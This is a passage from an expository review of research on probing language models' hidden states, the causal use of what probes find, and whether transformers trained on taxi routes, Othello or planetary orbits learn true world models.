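|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases in sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

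The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, did five times better on the sermons when probed than when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it to follow the instruction.

The researchers' own baseline gives a reason to doubt the probe results, because it used only the distance between phrases and scored 0.984, higher than any of the probes. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and adding the hidden states to the baseline made almost no difference. Because the hidden states came from the whole sermon, nearby phrases probably had similar states, and the probe could have used that similarity. The researchers shuffled the 20 candidates in the model's prompts to remove clues about position, so the probe may have had an easier problem than the model, which would fail the information criterion. GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 on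 the shuffled problem, so it can be solved, but this doesn't show that the small Llama model had solved it. Testing the probe on candidates at equal distances would make the comparison fairer.

The two measures agree on the stories, but this may be only because both methods failed to find the parallels. When prompted, the small model ranked a right candidate above a wrong one in only 49% of pairs, about what a random order would give.

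### Facts a model ranks first but never produces

Factual questions raise a different difficulty, because a model that gives one wrong answer may still rate the right one highly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Let *S* be any method of scoring an answer with information from the model. For a question *q*, take every pair of a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *a′*. Then

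K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is. "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct, and the wrong candidates are Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles, so there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the method ranks Boston above "NYC" but gets the other five pairs right, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

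This definition lets researchers compare knowledge inside and outside the model on the same scale. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from hidden states. If the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

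The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected each model's most probable answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and added the right answer if it was missing. A language model then judged which candidates were correct.

The internal score was higher than the external score for all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For example, an internal K of 0.70 and an external K of 0.50 would be a 40% gap. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

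In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of the questions, none of the samples was right, but the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it. Failing to generate the right answer limits the common method of generating many answers and picking the best. Picking by the internal score improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's single most probable answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had generated the answers that the internal score would have picked.

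The 9% is less surprising given that recognizing a right answer is easier than producing it, for models as for people. The result is good evidence that failure to produce a fact does not prove that the model lacks it. It is weaker evidence that the information was available to the model while it was answering, because the probe read hidden states that the model computed after seeing the candidate answer.

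The comparison also somewhat favours the internal score. The classifier trained on about 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores had no such training. The classifier's training data did not include the facts in the test, so it cannot have learned them there, but it could have learned general signs of a correct answer. The comparison included only three external scores, and a better way of reading the output might have narrowed the gap.

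### When one threshold hides the verdict

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the verdict in the model's hidden states was already visible in its output. They used the logit margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above 0. The margins for the four items below are invented.

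| Item | Does it follow? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| D | No | 1.7 | YES | NO |

All four margins are positive, so the model always answers YES and is right half the time. But both valid items have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 makes every answer correct without changing the model.

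Qwen3-0.6B behaved much like this. Its margins were positive on every item, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Their AUC was 0.887, so the output contained most of what the probe had found. The researchers fitted a single threshold of about 2.93 on 29 logical patterns and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same result without labelled examples by answering YES to the half of the items with the higher margins.

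The probe was right 89.8% of the time, so the threshold closed 31 of the roughly 40 percentage points separating the model's answers from the probe in accuracy. The remaining 9 points are the most likely to reflect knowledge that is missing from the output.

Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mainly stopped the model from always saying YES, and did little to help it separate valid conclusions from foils. Solved examples may have worked similarly in some of the theory-of-mind tests, where a model also chose between two answers. They can't have worked that way when GPT-4 learned to add in base 9, because no threshold turns a wrong sum into the right one. Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason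 at length raised its accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve with the original margins, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

The threshold of 2.93 depends on the prompt as well as the model. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models were close to guessing. The quality of the ranking varied much less. A threshold fitted to one wording therefore worked only partly for another, so it has to be estimated again for each new wording.

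Arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not, led to a different error. In one such test, the 4B model had an AUC of 0.03. It separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

Larger models had less to hide, as the table shows for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
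|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on free answers only because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Probes kept a small advantage even in the larger models. A probe correctly answered 63% of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong.

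Training to please users does not fully explain why a model says YES too often. The base version of the 0.6B model, which had no such training, also leaned toward YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Its problem was there before post-training, as with the grammar questions in 101 languages. The base 4B model did not show this lean toward YES.

### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

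When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to tell three situations apart.

| Situation | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the ranking is good but the threshold is wrong | High | High | A new threshold or solved examples |
| Misalignment: the model computes the verdict but its output does not reflect it | About 0.5 | High | Only access to the hidden states |
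| Absence: the probe finds no verdict | Low | Low | Nothing that relies on reading the hidden states |

They needed a task where the model's hidden states might not contain the answer and the wording of a candidate answer didn't reveal whether it was correct. In their maze task, an ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model has to say whether a given final position is right. For example, three steps left and two up take the ant to (−3, 2). Every wrong position is the right one for some other list of the same length, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500.

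Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to everything here as well. On lists of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to chance, which suggests that the verdict was nearly absent. It is reassuring that the probe did not find a verdict where there was probably none. A more powerful probe might have found something, so "absence" here means only that a linear probe detected nothing.

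On lists of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. These scores are 0.087 and 0.204 above guessing, so more than half of the signal the probe reads is missing from the output. Villuri and colleagues present this as a smaller version of the logic result, but the proportions are different. Their conclusion that hidden knowledge is mostly due to thresholds holds for the logic problems but not for the short mazes.

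A simple preference for "True" cannot produce the 40% gap that *Inside-Out* reports as evidence of hidden facts. The paper compares candidate answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. If the gap isn't due to the classifier's training, it looks more like misalignment. Recalling facts and checking short arguments may well differ in this respect.

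Other studies would benefit from reporting the margin. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid. Averaged over several sizes of Qwen3.5, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the researchers call an externalization failure. Both were wrong in 18% of cases.

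These percentages are less informative than they seem, because they are almost exactly what we would expect if the probe and the model were unrelated. In that case, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases, and both would be wrong in 17%. A model that always gave the same answer would produce the same result. The differences between types of problem are more informative. When the task was to work out the state of the world after an action, the probe was right 88% of the time, so the hidden states clearly contained the answer. On questions about landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, the probe was right only about 58% of the time. Better prompts are more likely to help with the first kind of problem, because the hidden states contain the answer more often.

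### When the answer's appearance is enough

In the logic and maze tests, the model's answer is a single word, so its correctness cannot be judged from its form. Many probing studies let the model write freely and train a probe to predict whether the text is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, asking models to write the conclusions themselves and using two stronger language models to judge the results.

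They then trained a simple classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With the judges' strict labels, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 on the 4B model's answers, compared with 0.818 for the probe on hidden states. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is visible in the answer itself.

A probe's results also depend on how the answers are labeled. Researchers often label answers automatically by checking for the right keywords. This method marked 15.7% of the answers correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains certain keywords depends partly on its length and form, so any hidden state that reflects length and form will help predict the label, and the probe will seem to detect correctness. Testing the probe on unseen logical patterns does not expose this mistake, because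 long and short answers occur in all of them. Before the model started writing, four features of the problem, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe did.

Hidden states may still contain additional knowledge when a model writes freely. To show that they do, researchers would need a classifier that reads the hidden states to outperform one that sees only the problem and the finished answer, with both tested on carefully checked labels.

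### From readable to used

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the hidden states contain the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the text, and later layers may leave much of it unused. When researchers probe a model of planetary orbits for the force on a planet, they also have to ask whether the model uses what the probe finds.

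To test for use, researchers alter the hidden state along the probe's direction *ŵ*, scaled to length 1. They either remove that direction or push the state along it by an amount λ:

Remove: h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Push: h′ = h + λŵ

If *h* is (3, 4) and *ŵ* is (1, 0), removing the component of *h* along *ŵ* gives (0, 4). A probe can no longer read anything along *ŵ*, and the rest of the state is unchanged. Any change to a hidden state may disturb the model, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

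Sometimes these tests confirm that a model uses the information a probe can read. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, encodes the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the critics praise" in "the author that the critics praise is famous". When researchers altered this information inside BERT, its choice between singular and plural verbs changed in the way English grammar predicts.

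Other information can be read from a model's hidden states even though the model barely uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on small models that learned to continue sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, even in kinds of sequence that the models had not seen in training, but removing that information had almost no effect on what the models did.

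Removing information can also have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small model went through a phase in training when it chose between two names less accurately than chance. A probe could read whether a name had appeared before. If this information had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 27.0% when the researchers removed two times the probe's direction, and to 23.0% when they removed four times the direction.

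Researchers have also asked when readable information begins to affect a model's answers, either during training or across the layers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. On four kinds of task, a probe read the right answer almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.990) after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The models' own scores for the answers improved much later. In the largest model, their AUC started at 0.524 and did not pass 0.9 until the last of the eight points.

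Xun then pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answers with that of equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, Xun detected no difference. The push made the answers worse in four combinations, all early in training, and improved them in one. With 48 tests at this significance level, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects, so the single improvement is weak evidence that the push helps.

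Xun describes this as a delay, in which information becomes readable before it affects the model's answers. The results are better evidence that the probe's direction had little influence at any stage, since a clear positive effect hardly ever appeared. The study also didn't settle its two main hypotheses, about how the timing changes with model size and training. A probe that is nearly perfect so early in training may be reading something simple about the prompt, which would explain why the models' answers don't depend on it. Xun also notes that a single push at one layer is a deliberately weak intervention, so other methods might have changed the answers.

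*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a delay between layers. It examined how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to, which it has to infer from the conversation. A probe read this information best at layer 8. Changing it there had no effect on the output, but the same change at around layer 36 had most of the expected effect. The probe had trouble reading the information at the layers where it mattered. Someone who picked the layer with the best probe score, as is common, would have concluded that the model ignored the other person's expertise. The experiment covers one model and 28 basic conversations that the model had generated, so the exact layers mean little for other models.

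Changing a hidden state along a probe's direction may not affect the model's behaviour, even if the model uses the property and encodes it nearby. The probe can rely on anything that correlates with the label, so its direction may be the wrong one to change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe down into many smaller features of the hidden state. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both this match and how active they were changed the behaviour nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases.

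An attempt to change a model's answer can also fail because the method doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested whether its method could change a model's answer at the position where the model gives it. The method changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information. That was the right decision, because without this check the result would have looked like proof that the model did not use it.

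For yes-or-no logic questions, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the causal test that Villuri and colleagues did not attempt. It separates a model's general tendency to answer "yes" from the part of its score that depends on the particular question. Switching off four of Qwen3-8B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, removed about 40% of the question-specific part, while switching off random heads removed at most 3%. Switching off the four heads also lowered accuracy, from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original wording, so the model had been using whatever they supplied. The model's answers became more consistent across equivalent wordings, which could have looked like an improvement if consistency were the only measure.

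A model can underuse information that is still able to influence its answers. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied models that take speech as input and often answer as if they had missed the speaker's tone. Probes could detect the tone at a late layer, and pushing the hidden state toward a particular tone shifted the models' answers to match. Information about tone could therefore affect the answers, but too little of it did in ordinary use.

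## Training models on worlds whose rules are known

Researchers who probe a language model seldom know exactly what its hidden states should contain, because nobody has a complete list of the facts and rules behind ordinary text. Some researchers therefore build a small artificial world, such as a street map or a board game, and train a model from scratch on sequences that follow its rules. They know the true state of this world after every step and which steps are legal next. They can then compare the accuracy of the model's predictions with the accuracy of its world model, which is its internal representation of those states and rules.

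### Near-perfect taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence contains a starting point, a destination, the turns between them as compass directions, and an end marker. The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. They made three sets: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained one model on each set. The shortest-path model had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

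For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. When the researchers gave a model a partial route from the test data, its most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because legal moves are good evidence of a world model only if a program without one would often make illegal moves. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, a program that picked columns at random, without tracking the game, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

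### Places that allow the same next move

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, suggests a better test. It covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let L(q) be the set of all sequences of moves that are legal from state *q*. If the description of the world contains no redundant states, then

if q₁ ≠ q₂, then L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂)

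Some sequence of moves is therefore legal from one of the two states but not the other, though it may need more than one move. For example, a walker on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5 can step left, step right or stay. The only illegal moves are stepping left from 1 and stepping right from 5.

| Moves | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Legal | Legal |
| Stay | Legal | Legal |
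| Right | Legal | Legal |
| Left, left | Illegal | Legal |
| Right, right, right | Legal | Illegal |

A model that confuses positions 2 and 3 can still choose a legal next move every time, and its mistake shows only when it has to say whether two steps left are possible. Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the interior, and the shortest sequences that distinguish the states the boundary. "Left, left" is on the boundary between 3 and 2, but "left, left, right" is not, because its first two moves already distinguish the two positions.

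They turned this idea into two tests. In both, the model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01. The compression test uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. It scores 0 for that pair if it accepts even one continuation after the first route that it rejects after the second. The distinction test uses routes to two different states and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that correctly distinguishes the two states.

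| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for location | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly but passed the compression test only half the time on average. The other two models scored badly on every measure except the older ones in the first two columns.

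The training routes may explain some of these models' low distinction scores. A model that has seen only efficient routes learns that taxis hardly ever turn away from their destination, so it gives such turns a tiny probability even where a street exists. The test then counts the street as unknown to the model. The compression test is less open to this objection because it compares two routes that lead to the same place and have the same destination, so the model's learned preference for efficient turns should apply equally after both.

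### The implied map and the detours

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. They kept every intersection in its real place and added a false street only when they could not draw a route without one. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes after changing turns at random, as often as the model made errors. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so random mistakes alone do not explain the model's errors.

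They then replaced some of each model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

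The collapse is severe only for the models trained on efficient routes. The random-walk model still worked well when detours replaced half its turns, and its performance dropped noticeably only when they replaced three quarters. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

The same contrast appeared in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip disks on an 8 × 8 board. A model trained on championship games failed most compression tests and also failed as soon as the researchers substituted other legal moves. A model trained on artificially generated games did well on both kinds of test. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games, like shortest paths, omit much of what the rules allow.

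Language models not specially trained for the task showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further statements were possible. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best score among eight models was 0.53.

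### Whether the taxi model has a map after all

Some of the random-walk model's trouble came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks six times instead of once, because performance was still improving after the first pass. They also tried other training goals, including one that trains the model to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next turn. This is meant to encourage the model to summarize its situation at every step instead of looking back over the whole route.

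| Training goal | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next eight turns | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next eight turns, joint version | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next hidden states | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Even with the ordinary goal, these results are better than the original 0.50 and 74%. The table also casts doubt on whether compression scores predict how well a model handles detours, since the joint version has half the compression score of ordinary training but handles detours slightly better. Predicting several turns did not improve compression here, although *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* found in 2026 that it did for models trained on shortest paths.

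Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) raised a more basic challenge in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examined the hidden states of the large random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average. The resulting patterns identified the taxi's location in new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A linear probe for the streets, tested on intersections it had not been trained on, correctly predicted the next intersection after a legal move in 89.2% of cases.

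The original study had already found that a probe could read the taxi's location. Beckmann and colleagues went on to test whether the model uses it. Suppose the taxi is one move from its destination, at intersection X, and that another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The researchers changed the hidden state *h* to

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

where *u* is the pattern for each intersection. If the model navigates by these patterns, it should now choose the turn that would be right from T. It did so in 93% of 200 cases. Without the change it never did, and patterns for random intersections produced the same turn in only 8%. This is strong evidence of use, and few of the probing studies on language models have anything comparable.

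The model drives down streets that don't exist because its internal patterns for different intersections overlap. It has to fit more than 4,500 patterns into a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, and most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The pattern for the true location is normally by far the strongest, but when it weakens, the overlapping pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The true location's pattern is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the positions in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated to reproduce the map test. Repeated detours also put the taxi in this situation.

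Their result on compression is the most damaging to the original interpretation. In each of 146 pairs of routes, the hidden states identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The researchers then moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations but left the two starting routes unchanged. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The model still kept track of where the two routes met, but it had trouble later, on the long continuations.

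When Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the true intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. This change gives the model its correct location, so the gains show that the model can use a clear signal. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The two groups disagree partly about what counts as recovering a world. Vafa and colleagues judge by output, so a model recovers the map if it accepts every legal sequence and no others. The random-walk model doesn't meet that standard, and the reason matters little to someone following its directions. But the strange map Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes poorly represents what the model has stored. The model seems to fail more because it sometimes applies its knowledge to the wrong place than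 because it lacks that knowledge.

The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 12.7% of intersections were reliably readable in one of these models and 17.1% in the other, and the probe for streets was right in 23.5% and 12.2% of cases, respectively. Both models had a usable internal compass that pointed towards the destination, which is most of what a taxi needs if it never has to leave the best route.

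### A test built from new tasks

The tests so far examine a finished model, while *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model learns something new. A learner given a few examples has to guess how to treat cases it has not seen, and its tendency to guess one way rather than another is its inductive bias. Someone who thinks of a game in terms of board positions will expect two move orders that lead to the same position to have the same value. A model that has learned the states of its world should generalise in the same way.

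The inductive bias probe tests this with made-up tasks. For the five-position line it works as follows:

1. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Suppose position 3 gets a 0.
2. Choose 100 sequences of moves and label each by the position where it ends. From a start at position 1, "right, right" ends at 3, so its label is 0.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples.
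4. Have this copy label new sequences. "Right, stay, right" also ends at 3, so it should get a 0 as well.
5. Repeat everything with new coin tosses, 100 times in all, and compare the labels that pairs of sequences received.

Let φ(x) be the state in which sequence *x* ends, and m_D(x) the label that the model gives it after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores are

Respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

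Distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are taken over pairs of sequences and over datasets. Coin tosses give two different positions the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw distinguishing score of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. A model that gives every sequence the same label gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing states, while one that labels at random gets the opposite scores, so neither score means much alone.

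Unlike reading hidden states, the probe tests the model's behavior, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the right format for the information. Its weakness is that it relies on fine-tuning, and a model with a good map in its hidden states, like the random-walk taxi model, may learn a new task from 100 examples without using that map.

### Five architectures on the line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five kinds of network. Four of them carry forward a fixed-size summary of the sequence from step to step: the older recurrent network (RNN), its refinement the LSTM, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. The fifth, the transformer, can look back at every earlier step. After ordinary training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% in Othello, but their probe scores were much lower.

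| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, the transformer did worst on both scores. All the networks did well when the line had only two or three positions and got worse as it grew. In Othello, the transformer had the highest score for respecting state, so the ranking of architectures depends on the world. The Othello test was narrow, using 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders. This kept a network from succeeding just by detecting that two sequences contained the same moves.

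All five architectures scored lower for distinguishing state after training on Othello than before it. This may mean little for the RNN, because its untrained version scored 0.23 for respecting state and 0.99 for distinguishing it, which is close to labelling at random. But learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike. Its distinguishing score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while its score for respecting state stayed at about 0.70.

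Prior training on moves did help when the researchers trained the networks to answer three real questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more disks. It helped every architecture on all three questions, and raised the transformer's accuracy on the disk question from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer could not have gained so much if training on moves had taught it nothing useful about the board.

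Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores also did better on these questions. They combine the two scores as respecting / (1 − distinguishing) and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, omitting the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher combined score tended to be less accurate. The negative correlations come mostly from the untrained RNN, whose near-random labels give it a combined score of 22.8, while no other network scores above 5. The correlations are therefore poor evidence that the probe predicts success on useful tasks.

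### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by the true state, they may generalise by something simpler, such as the set of legal moves. A network trained to predict moves needs to know which moves are legal, and many different boards allow the same ones. Vafa and colleagues calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second. On the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 share the same legal moves, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. The other four networks also scored lower on the first kind of pair in both worlds.

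The result on the line has another possible explanation. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3. A network that tracks its position only roughly would confuse neighbours most often and produce the same result. Othello has no such simple ordering. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it wrote frequently allowed exactly the right moves. This fits the idea that the network groups boards by their legal moves, but the evidence would be stronger if the same number of randomly placed errors usually changed which moves were legal.

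Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model but viewed it more favourably. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the model's pattern was closer to the average of its own group than to any other group's average. The model could still distinguish nearly all the intersections. They argue that the grouping limits the damage when patterns interfere. If the model briefly confuses its location with another that has the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can recover from its record of earlier positions.

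This weakens the argument that a network lacks a world model because it groups states by their legal moves. Such a network could have no finer distinctions, or it could keep them within those groups. The small datasets in the inductive bias probe may favour the large differences between groups over the small ones within them. Nobody has yet combined the two methods on the same Othello network, though doing so would help settle the question.

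### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made accurate prediction possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained only to predict positions would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

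They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, which gave 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (an R² above 0.9999). High scores are easy to get on this task because planets barely move between some observations. Repeating the last position removes about 99.8% of the squared error that remains after guessing each orbit's average. But the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, so it had learned how planets move.

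In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends on a short list of numbers: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These make up the state. Since they vary continuously, labels of 0 and 1 no longer suit the probe. The researchers instead made 100 small datasets in which the output was a weighted sum of the state's numbers, and fine-tuned the model on each. For any two points *x* and *x′* they then measured how alike its predictions were:

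I(x, x′) = − average over datasets of ( m_D(x) − m_D(x′) )²

They compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer based its generalisations on Newton's state, the two quantities would rise and fall together, but they largely didn't. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

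In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. They first gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

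The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a model can't infer a small planet's mass from positions alone, because light and heavy planets fall towards the sun in almost the same way. The researchers dealt with much of this problem by including the true force at two moments of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses are fixed within an orbit, so only the distance changes between those moments and the rest. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression on that model's predictions gave F ∝ m₁ / e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

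These experiments show convincingly that the model did not apply Newton's law to a task that called for it. They are weaker evidence that it "constructs different laws" for different galaxies, as the researchers put it. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, and if the model's predictions are merely inaccurate, the best-fitting formula may change with every sample.

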